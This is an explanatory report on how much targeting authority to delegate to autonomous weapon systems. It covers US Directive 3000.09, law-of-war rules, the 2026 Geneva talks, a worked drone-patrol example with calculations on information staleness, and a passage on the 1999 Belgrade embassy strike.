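# How much decision-making authority to give an autonomous weapon system

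## What it means to give a weapon authority to decide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. People still design it, choose where to send it and switch it on, but they do not pick the vehicle, aircraft or person it strikes. Such weapons predate the current debate about them. Since the early 1980s, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react.

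Interest in autonomous weapons has grown as drones have become cheap and software has become better at recognising objects in images. Drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Most of those drones need a constant link to a human operator, and jamming can cut it. Much of the military appeal of autonomy is that a drone could finish its mission without that link.

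A weapon system's decision-making authority is the set of decisions it may make without a person's approval, within limits on targets, actions, area and time. This authority can be narrower than the system's capability. For example, a weapon may have software that can choose targets, but its commander may run it in a mode that requires an operator to choose them.

An autonomous weapon "decides" only in a loose sense. Its program compares sensor readings with a target profile, which is the sensor pattern or other criteria it uses to classify something as a valid target, and a close enough match triggers the next step. Any weighing of reasons happened earlier, when people wrote the profile and set the limits.

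### The decisions inside a single attack

Armed forces usually break an attack into steps. The names of the steps vary between services, but a six-step version is enough to show where a machine can take over from a person.

| Decision | What it settles | A machine doing this part |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Is something there? | A radar flags a moving object |
| Identify | What is it? | Software labels the object as a military truck |
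| Track | Where is it now, and is it still the same object? | A camera follows the truck through traffic |
| Select | Is this the object to attack? | A program matches the truck to a target profile and picks it |
| Attack | When and how does force reach it? | A missile steers itself over the last stretch |
| Assess | What did the attack do? | Software compares images from before and after |

A person or a machine can do the task in each row. CSIS counts three to six people involved in one strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Automatic target recognition already does part of the identifying there, and the commander can still select the target. With a "fire and forget" missile, the pilot selects the target and the missile guides itself. A ship's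 defensive gun in automatic mode does every step from finding a target to attacking it while the crew watches.

US policy classifies a weapon mainly by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An operator who marks four tanks on a screen has therefore selected the targets, but if the operator orders the weapon to hit any tank of a given model in a valley, the weapon makes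 the selection and is autonomous.

The same missile can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how people use it and what else is nearby, so inspecting the hardware is not enough to classify it. Some homing munitions find their target only after launch. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

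The functions in the table also overlap. Delegating identification to software delegates part of the selection too, even if the paperwork records the selection as the operator's. Suppose software labels twelve objects as rocket launchers and an operator picks three of them. The operator chooses only among objects the software has labeled, and if one of the three is mislabeled, that choice is wrong.

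### The human's place, and the limits of the grant

People often classify these arrangements by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop an individual attack in time. The U.S. Department of Defense reserves the label "operator-supervised" for weapons whose operators can step in before unacceptable damage occurs. The department's directive still counts these weapons as autonomous weapon systems because they can select and attack targets without further human input.

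The loop labels describe one attack at a time and leave out most of what a grant of authority contains. For example, one system might be allowed to fire at incoming missiles close to a ship for ten minutes, and another to hunt vehicles across a province for a week. If neither has a human in or on the loop, both carry the same label, even though the second has far more authority.

The grant therefore needs limits of its own. A limit on targets sets which profiles the system may act on, and a limit on actions sets what it may do to them: track, warn, jam, disable or destroy. Limits on area and time cap the number of situations the system can meet that nobody has examined in advance. A commander who activates the system authorises attacks whose details are not yet settled, based on what is known at that moment. If civilian traffic is spread evenly, doubling both the area and the hours quadruples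 the traffic the system is exposed to, and the longer period also leaves the commander's information more out of date. The directive therefore requires weapons to complete engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

### Three rules of the law of war

A commander cannot give a weapon permission that the commander does not have. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, restricts every attack, whatever the weapon, and three of its rules are most relevant to delegation. These rules are best known from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the three rules in substance.

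- Distinction: attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the military ones. A tank on a road is a lawful target; the bus behind it is not.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Destroying one parked supply truck does not justify bringing down the occupied apartment block beside it.
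- Precautions in attack: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce the harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If striking a depot after its civilian workers have gone home would bring the same military result, the commander should wait.

These duties fall on people, not machines, so the person who activates an autonomous weapon has to be able to meet them through how the weapon is set up and limited. This seems more feasible for some rules than others. Distinction is partly classification, which software can attempt, at least for objects with a recognisable shape or signal. It is much harder with people, because their status can depend on what they are doing. A soldier who is surrendering, for example, is no longer a lawful target. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military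 advantage, and the advantage of destroying a truck may disappear when the battle moves on, even though the truck looks the same. The duty to call off an attack can only be met if someone, or something, can notice that the facts have changed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then US deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text dates from January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

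Pentagon policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack, though readers often think it does one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The 2023 text keeps the same approach. A commander who decides to use an autonomous weapon in a certain place, for a certain purpose and with certain limits may have exercised enough judgment, even though no one approves the individual attacks.

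The U.S. Department of Defense directive also sets more concrete requirements. Controls must show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Those who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. The weapons must undergo realistic testing, and many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. Excluding mines is more a policy choice than a logical one, since a mine also strikes without further human action once laid.

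The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government defended the vagueness in an August 2018 white paper, arguing that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A single fixed level would probably be wrong for the ship's gun or for the week-long hunt, but the directive gives no method for finding the right level in a given case. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but gives no figure, so an official can comply with the whole directive and still have to decide what level of judgment is appropriate and how much risk is acceptable.

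Congress has begun to specify what human judgment over an autonomous weapon requires. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, 2026. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate, that fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its target selection. It would also forbid using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate language would get through Congress. Even if it does, its requirements would mostly ensure that operators can exercise judgment, without settling how much judgment a given attack needs.

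### The 2026 revision and the quarrel over definitions

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported the order and the first objection to it, a June 12 letter from Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran. Gallego (2026) asked what the department was doing to keep a hurried rewrite from harming civilians or friendly forces, and was especially concerned about changes that would shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators.

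The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. No reissued text had been found by early December 2026, though the department may have made changes without publishing them. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, but does not require him to notify the public. Until a new version appears, the January 2023 wording is the one to work from.

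Much of the argument about the rewrite concerns what the directive should count as a weapon. CSIS contends that officials still picture a drone or a missile when they read "autonomous weapon system", while targets are increasingly chosen by the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns drones to targets. Its proposed definition covers any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, whether the agent is built into a munition or is part of the software that commands one. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people routinely conflate the existing categories and that the definitions only need tightening.

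The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. The existing test already depends on what a system does, as CSIS acknowledges, so software that selected targets and launched weapons at them would meet it on a natural reading. The two disagree mainly about software that only makes recommendations. CSIS places under the directive any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include advisory tools that its own definition leaves out. The CSIS paper also lends some support to Tan's complaint about confused categories, because it states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The part of the CSIS argument that helps in deciding how much to delegate does not depend on the label: if targeting software selects the targets, the grant of authority has to cover that software,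 even when the drone it commands is quite simple.

Loose terms have already had consequences. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Directive 3000.09 has no "fully autonomous" category, so a contract that used the phrase would still have to specify whether it covered a weapon that a supervisor can stop.

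### The Geneva talks

International negotiations have had similar trouble with wording. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028.

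The proposal failed within the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed through the last night. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

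Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules, according to the legal news service Jurist. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist makes a weaker claim about the same 98 states, that they support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one.

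On the other side, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the diluted result to both countries. Løvold says both spent months weakening earlier drafts, but only Russia held out over the final wording.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the Geneva talks, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and campaigners objected that the outcome delays a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. Ziegler (2026) is more reserved than the Swiss government, as his title shows: *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

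A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The treaty's members will then decide on the instrument's legal form, and Russia or the United States could again refuse. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. In the meantime, decisions about an autonomous weapon have to rest on the existing law of war and the rules of the country fielding it.

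## Setting out the decision: targets, actions, area and time

Anyone deciding how much authority to give an autonomous weapon must first write down which objects it may attack, what it may do to them, where, and until when. A proposal to "use drones against missile launchers" leaves most of this open, so two officers could approve it while picturing quite different weapons.

An invented case, the patrol example, supplies the numbers for calculations from here on. A commander wants to send a group of armed drones to search 100 square kilometres for two hours. The area contains 1,000 vehicles. Five of them are enemy missile launchers, and the other 995 are something else, in many cases civilian cars and lorries. The drones examine each vehicle once, and their software classes it either as a launcher or as something else. They carry enough munitions to attack every vehicle that the software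 classes as a launcher. The commander has to decide whether they may do so without asking anyone. (A real commander would have only rough estimates of these numbers, but fixed ones make the arithmetic possible.)

### What "selecting" a target covers

People would do much of the target selection before take-off, even if the drones are described as selecting their own targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) shows that NATO doctrine treats selection as a long process of narrowing down rather than a single choice. The alliance's political council approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staff build a file on each candidate, test the intelligence behind it and check that an attack would be lawful, and the commander approves a ranked list. Just before the attack, somebody confirms that the object in view is the one on the list.

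An autonomous weapon takes over the last part of this process. Sari thinks it is unrealistic for now for a deployed weapon to run the whole process, because it would need close to the computing power of an intelligence headquarters and would have to judge which sources to believe. The hard questions arise when people choose a category of target and the machine finds the targets that belong to it.

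In the patrol example, people would decide that missile launchers are a lawful and worthwhile category of target. They would also build the target profile, decide how close a match has to be, and set an order of priority in case the drones find several launchers at once. The drones would search, classify each vehicle, and track and attack any that match. No person would judge any particular vehicle, which is why the patrol counts as autonomous under the US directive. The June 2026 draft from the UN talks uses a similar test, excluding a weapon when the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

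This division of labour creates a legal difficulty. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the object about to be hit, not to its category. Rocket launchers are military equipment wherever they are, but that does not establish that the object in front of the camera is a launcher and not a lorry. He splits verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the first three tasks. People can decide in advance that launchers are lawful targets, but they cannot confirm an individual launcher that nobody has found yet.

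A written grant also has to cover choices that look like technical settings. For example, the pilot assigns a target to each SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. If the bomb cannot find that target, the manufacturer leaves it to the user's policy whether it may attack another, and has described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. With that upgrade, one line in the rules of engagement could allow the bomb to choose a target itself. The grant should also state whether the target profile can change after activation. Sari points out that if a system adjusted its own profile or threshold, it would be less clear whether it was applying the commander's definition of a target or rewriting it.

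### Ranking targets by what a sensor can establish

In the law of war, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Sensors can often detect what an object is, but they are much worse at establishing what someone is using it for or intends to do with it. Objects that are military by nature are therefore generally easier for a weapon system to identify than those that qualify by use or purpose.

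| Target type | What sensors can detect | What they may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Speed, size and path | Little, unless friendly or civilian aircraft are flying nearby |
| Radar emitter | A signal that matches a known air-defence radar | Who or what is next to the radar |
| Military vehicle | Shape, heat and movement | Whether it is a similar civilian vehicle, and whether the crew has given up |
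| Dual-use object, such as a bridge | What the object is | Whether armed forces are using it now |
| Person | A body, its movements, perhaps a weapon | Whether the person is a fighter, is surrendering or is wounded |

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains why the top of the table is easier. If a profile matches only objects that are military by nature, such as naval vessels or incoming missiles, a user may reasonably assume when switching the weapon on that every match will be a lawful target. The user can't assume this about a bridge, which becomes a target through its use, or about a house, which stops being a target when the soldiers inside move out, although it looks the same.

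Most current uses fall near the top of the table. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports that autonomous weapons already attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. It also warns that the constraints on where these weapons operate and what they attack are loosening.

The launchers in the patrol example belong in the middle. They are clearly military, so the difficulty is telling them from lorries. A camera-based profile does this with visual features learned from examples, which it uses as a proxy for the fact that matters legally. Testing is needed to measure how often this proxy fails.

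People are at the bottom because sensors mostly can't detect what makes someone a lawful target, and a person's status can change within seconds. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while doing so and regains it when they stop. Soldiers are protected once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The outward signs are ambiguous because a man lying still in a ditch may be wounded, hiding or taking aim. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons struggle to tell civilians from combatants and to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

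The law also prohibits "no quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people could violate this rule. A soldier cannot surrender to a weapon that has no way to recognise surrender. The ICRC also worries that weapons built for war would move into policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

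Better software could narrow the gap, since a program can learn to recognise a white flag. But Boulanin and colleagues argue that even a weapon programmed to hold fire at a white flag would lack a person's ability to adapt to the situation. People who want to surrender do not always have a flag, and programmers would have to anticipate the other ways they might show it.

### Two weapons at opposite ends

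The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its crew does not need to know where the target is. Before launch, the crew gives it an area to search and a library of signals from hostile air-defence radars. The Harpy compares each signal it detects with the library and dives onto a radar whose signal matches. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the attack ends automatically.

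Sari regards this as a modest delegation, because the Harpy confirms its target by the same feature that defines the target category. A hostile radar signal comes from a hostile radar. A decoy could imitate the signal, but few civilians own decoys. The abort rule is also cautious, because a silent radar is still military equipment, but the weapon breaks off since it can no longer confirm what it is diving at. The signal doesn't show what is around the radar. A radar beside a clinic transmits the same way as one in an empty field, so the crew has to deal with that risk when they choose the area.

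The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea. Its target profile is little more than a human being in a forbidden place, because anyone who enters the zone counts as an enemy. When the gun detects someone, that person has a short time to speak an access code, which the gun checks by voice recognition. If the person doesn't give the right code, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its other weapons. An operator can override it.

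Here location serves as a proxy for the person's status. That may be a fair presumption on a closed and heavily patrolled border, but a defector who walks across to surrender will not know the code. It is also unclear how much the gun can do alone. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a "fully-automatic" firing mode, but a Samsung Techwin spokesperson said in 2010 that the robots could not automatically fire at people or objects they detected.

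These weapons differ in ways that a single scale from less to more autonomous would not capture. The Harpy looks for targets that are easy to identify, but it searches a large area and its only action is irreversible. The SGR-A1 has the hardest kind of target to identify, though it stays in one place and some of its responses are mild.

### Grading the actions

The same match between a sensor reading and a target profile can trigger very different actions, so a grant of authority should list each action separately. A sensible order is from easiest to hardest to undo.

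| Action | What a mistaken match costs |
|---|---|
| Observe | Wasted sensor time |
| Warn | People stop or leave for no reason, and the enemy may learn that the weapon is there |
| Jam | Radio links fail until the jamming ends |
| Disable | Someone has to repair the object, and people in it or near it may be hurt |
| Destroy | Nothing can undo it |

A reversible action can still do serious harm. If jamming blocks an ambulance crew's radio for ten minutes, a patient may die in that time, even though the radio works again afterwards. Ranking actions by how reversible they are is still a useful guide to how much evidence each one needs. A one-in-three chance that a vehicle is a launcher is enough to justify keeping a camera on it, but far too low to justify destroying it.

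One system can therefore have authority for some actions and not others. The commander in the patrol example could let the drones search for, classify and follow vehicles on their own, but require a person to approve any attack. The drones would keep most of their value, because people are slow at finding five vehicles in 100 square kilometres. However, someone would have to be available to respond to approval requests over a radio link that the enemy may jam.

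The grant must also specify what happens when something goes wrong. Boulanin and colleagues suggest a fail-safe that makes the weapon stop, return to a set area or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its limits. For the patrol, the commander would need to decide what a drone does if it loses its link while following a suspected launcher. If the drone may then attack, enemy jamming that cuts the link would also remove the requirement for approval.

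### Limits on area and time

Limits on area and time are simpler to apply than limits on targets because they do not require the weapon to recognise anything. A drone needs only its position and the time, although jamming can interfere with satellite navigation. Commanders can also mark places inside the area, such as schools and hospitals, where the weapon may never strike.

The contents of an area often matter more than its size. If the vehicles in the patrol example are spread evenly, halving the area at random leaves 500 vehicles and, on average, two and a half launchers, so the expected benefit falls by half along with the risk. If intelligence instead places all five launchers in a wooded corner with only 200 of the vehicles, confining the patrol to that corner removes 800 vehicles from danger and loses no launchers. One vehicle in 40 would then be a launcher, compared with one in 200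 across the whole area.

The boundary works best if armed forces can also control what enters the area. At sea and in the air, they can declare exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft. On land, they can put up barriers and warning signs. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that these measures are enough in populated places, and add that clearing an area does not release commanders from their legal duties inside it.

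The longer a weapon is active, the more likely it is that civilians will arrive or soldiers will surrender. Where such changes are likely, Boulanin and colleagues say users need to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. If jamming could prevent that, users have to rely more on limits set before launch.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins, and the answer affects how tight the limits should be. Boulanin and colleagues date it from activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. The patrol would then be one two-hour attack, and before the drones took off, the commander would have to be able to judge every strike they might make. Others hold that an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects an object, which would make each strike a separate attack. The activation view seems better for planning,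 whatever its merits in law, because activation may be the last time a person decides anything.

The grant of authority should also limit the number of attacks. The proposed patrol has no such limit, so the number of strikes depends on how many vehicles the software classifies as launchers. If the software misidentified vehicles across the whole area, nothing in the grant would stop it from continuing to strike them.

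### Whether some decisions should never be delegated

The report so far has treated authority as a matter of degree, but the ICRC and the campaigners for a ban hold that some decisions should stay with people however well a machine performs. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. In a joint appeal that month, the ICRC and the United Nations stopped short of calling for a blanket ban, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

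The moral case rests largely on human dignity. It holds that a decision to kill someone has to recognise that person as a human being, which takes a moral agent capable of weighing reasons. Software can only compare data with a profile, so when a weapon kills someone for matching a profile, no one has considered whether that person should die. Amoroso and Tamburrini say in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) that such victims cannot appeal to the humanity they share with the other side. The argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon, and it covers soldiers as well as civilians.

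Those who think outcomes should settle the question reply that if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same place, refusing to use it means more civilians die. They can add that soldiers using older weapons also kill people without considering them individually, since an artillery crew firing at map coordinates may know nothing about the people there. Boulanin and colleagues concede part of this, noting that relying on data such as a mobile phone signal to decide whether to attack someone might raise the same concern even without an autonomous weapon.

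Defenders of the dignity argument reply to the artillery comparison that somebody chose where and when to fire, and could have held fire out of mercy even where the law allowed the attack. A person who activates an autonomous weapon, they say, does not know whom it will strike, or when. But this makes the objection one about the distance between the human choice and the strike, which tight limits on area and time can shorten. The outcome argument has a weakness too, because it needs evidence that the weapon does better in the kind of place where the commander wants to use it. It also leaves open whose outcomes count, since an army may value its own soldiers' safety above that of nearby civilians.

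Taken strictly, the dignity argument also rules out more than the ICRC proposes to ban, because tanks and warships have crews. Boulanin and colleagues accept that requiring human reasoning behind every use of force would generally exclude autonomous weapons, except perhaps against uninhabited targets such as missiles and drones. Yet the ICRC's proposal would leave room for an autonomous attack on a crewed warship and forbid one on a soldier standing on the shore. The limits of sensors explain that difference better than dignity does, since a warship is recognisably military, while a soldier's status can change with a gesture. That is a strong reason for keeping people off the list of permitted targets today, but better technology could in principle weaken it.

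The ICRC also argues on legal grounds that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. People would then have to make that judgement for every possible strike when they activate the weapon. Sari objects that people cannot verify a target before anyone has found it. He concludes that if only humans may verify targets, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, a position that neither the ICRC nor most governments hold.

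His dilemma is less strict than it looks. For a narrow profile in an empty stretch of sea, a commander may have good grounds at launch for believing that anything the weapon matches will be a lawful target, and that may be the only feasible verification. The same belief would be hard to justify for the patrol, with 995 other vehicles around. Sari also says that where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, the law requires them to do so, other things being equal.

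### Matching control to the case

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who favour binding rules, think attempts to set one standard of human control have been either too permissive or too strict. They find a Dutch approach that locates control in the planning stage too permissive because it lets a weapon roam among civilians based on an earlier decision. They also object to demanding the same close control everywhere, since this would outlaw rocket and missile defences that few people object to.

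They propose rules that depend on the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. Each rule assigns one of five levels of control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. The human is on the loop.
5. The human is out of the loop.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. Level 3 can be enough for targets that planners have already identified, or for targets of opportunity in a structured setting where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present. Level 4 is acceptable for defending occupied sites and vehicles, for example with guns that shoot down incoming shells. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are reasons for more human control. Level 5 is considered incompatible with meaningful control for any weapon.

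Under this scheme the commander's proposal fails. The patrol is offensive, its targets are in unknown positions, the launchers probably have crews, and there is civilian traffic throughout the area. None of the exceptions applies, so a person would have to choose each target, though the drones could still search for targets and suggest them. Clearing the area of civilians might lower the requirement to level 3.

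The paper proposes that states agree on the exceptions internationally. They have not done so, but a defence ministry could adopt the same method in its own rules. One advantage of the method is that it gives an answer before anyone has measured how well the software works. Someone who judges by outcomes would also see this as a defect, because they would want to know how often the drones mistake a lorry for a launcher, and how often a person looking at the same picture would make the same mistake.

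## Judging the accuracy and age of the information

Software that never confused a lorry with a launcher could still attack the wrong thing, because an attack also depends on information that other people supplied. By the time the patrol takes off, someone has told the commander that there are launchers in the area, someone else has mapped the schools and hospitals that the drones must avoid, and engineers have built the target profile from older pictures of launchers. At the moment of attack, the software may be using a three-year-old map with a camera image taken a fraction of a second earlier.

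### Four ways information fails

Information can be wrong from the start, out of date, incomplete, or falsified by an enemy, and each of these problems needs a different check.

| Failure | In the patrol example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when recorded | An analyst mistyped a hospital's coordinates, so the drones avoid an empty field | A second source that did not copy the first |
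| Right but out of date | A launcher was in a barn at noon and left at ten past | A new observation of the same fact |
| Right but incomplete | The camera shows a launcher but not the family sheltering behind it | Another sensor or viewpoint, or someone who knows the place |
| Falsified | The enemy puts out a dummy launcher | A source that the enemy does not control |

A limit on the age of information helps only with the second row. Falsified data can be one second old.

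*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) gives an example of deception. A soldier in a tank is about to fire at a lawful target when a warning appears on a normally reliable data feed that people are walking past the building. An enemy has tampered with the feed and faked the warning, but by coincidence there really are civilians outside. The soldier's belief that civilians are there is true and she has good reason to hold it, yet she would believe the same thing if the street were empty.

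Devitt draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if the belief "tracks" the fact, meaning it would change if the fact did. Any source can be tested in a similar way, by asking whether its output would be different if the facts were different. A live camera usually passes this test for a vehicle's position, but a database entry fails it for anything that can change, because the entry stays the same until somebody edits it.

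In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), an autonomy analyst for the US Joint Staff, writes that machines can be deceived in ways that people cannot, because they lack common sense and a general frame of reference for judging faulty data. A person might notice that a supposed launcher has left no tracks in wet mud, while software checks only for the features it has learned. Hall also warns that a cyberattack could corrupt the weapon's own algorithms. The weapon could then make mistakes even with accurate information.

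The false feed also deceives the human soldier in the tank, because she has no other information. An operator probably helps most against deception when they have information that the machine lacks.

### What a fresh look can correct

A new sensor reading can correct an old record only if the sensor can observe what the record describes. Live video from a drone can correct an old report of a launcher's location because the camera can see where the launcher is. It cannot add a missing clinic to the map if the clinic looks like the houses around it. A new image can even make a bad record seem more credible, because it shows a building exactly where the record placed one.

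Combining several sources, which armed forces call data fusion, helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose two sources each mislabel a civilian building as military one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same building one time in a hundred. If both labels were copied from the same old entry, both will be wrong one time in ten, so their agreement adds nothing. Anyone reviewing a target supported by several sources should ask where each source got its information.

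### How quickly facts go stale

The age of information is the time between an observation and the action that relies on it. Information is stale once the facts may have changed, and how soon that happens depends on the fact. A bridge can stay in place for a century, but a vehicle on a road may move within seconds.

Suppose a drone in the patrol example sees a launcher and then loses it behind trees. The launcher can drive at 40 km/h. After 3 minutes it could be up to 2 km away in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of 12.6 square kilometres (π × 2²). After 15 minutes it could be up to 10 km away, and the circle is 314 square kilometres. The circle is 25 times as large when the sighting is five times as old, because the area grows with the square of the distance.

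The circle outgrows the entire 100-square-kilometre patrol area in about eight and a half minutes. With ten vehicles per square kilometre, a sighting that is 3 minutes old already leaves about 126 vehicles to choose from. The circle's area and the vehicle count are upper limits, since real launchers mostly keep to roads and cannot drive through rivers.

Suppose a drone finds that a site is clear of civilians, and civilian vehicles arrive there at random, six an hour on average. The chance that none has arrived *t* hours after the finding is e^(−6*t*), where e is about 2.718. After 10 minutes, the chance that the site is still clear is 37 percent. To keep that chance at 90 percent or higher, the commander would have to act within about a minute of the finding.

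| Age of the information | Area the launcher could be in | Chance that the site is still clear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.01 km² | 99% |
| 1 minute | 1.4 km² | 90% |
| 3 minutes | 12.6 km² | 74% |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 37% |
| 15 minutes | 314 km² | 22% |

The last column is valid only if civilians arrive at random. They often arrive together, for example when a market opens, so an average over a whole day can be badly wrong for a particular ten minutes.

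Information also keeps ageing after launch. Devitt points out that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and on what can change in the meantime, such as a child walking into the target building. Autonomy has an advantage here, because a weapon that checks the target again with its sensor just before impact, and can call off the attack, acts on newer information than a missile that flies to coordinates someone chose an hour earlier. This advantage is limited to what the sensor can observe.

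Developers can limit part of the delay by setting a requirement for it. Under Hall's illustrative performance requirements for autonomous weapons, data may take no more than 5 seconds to pass between systems, and the objective is 2 seconds. The launcher can move at most 56 metres in 5 seconds and 22 metres in 2 seconds. A drone that receives a position this quickly should usually be able to find the right vehicle, unless the launcher is in heavy traffic.

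The requirement limits only how long data take to travel, not how old the observation was when it was sent, and it doesn't ensure that the observation was accurate. A network could deliver a ten-year-old record of a building in two seconds and meet the objective. Another row of the same table allows two minutes for passing on the data from finding a target, and by then the launcher could be 1.3 km away. So when a supplier quotes a latency figure, the buyer needs to know which moment it is measured from.

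### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the coordinates planners had chosen, but the CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away.

George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the error to a House committee that July. An officer had estimated the agency's position from its street address, using a method unsuitable for choosing a bombing target, so the location was wrong when recorded. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Nothing in the satellite images marked the building as an embassy.

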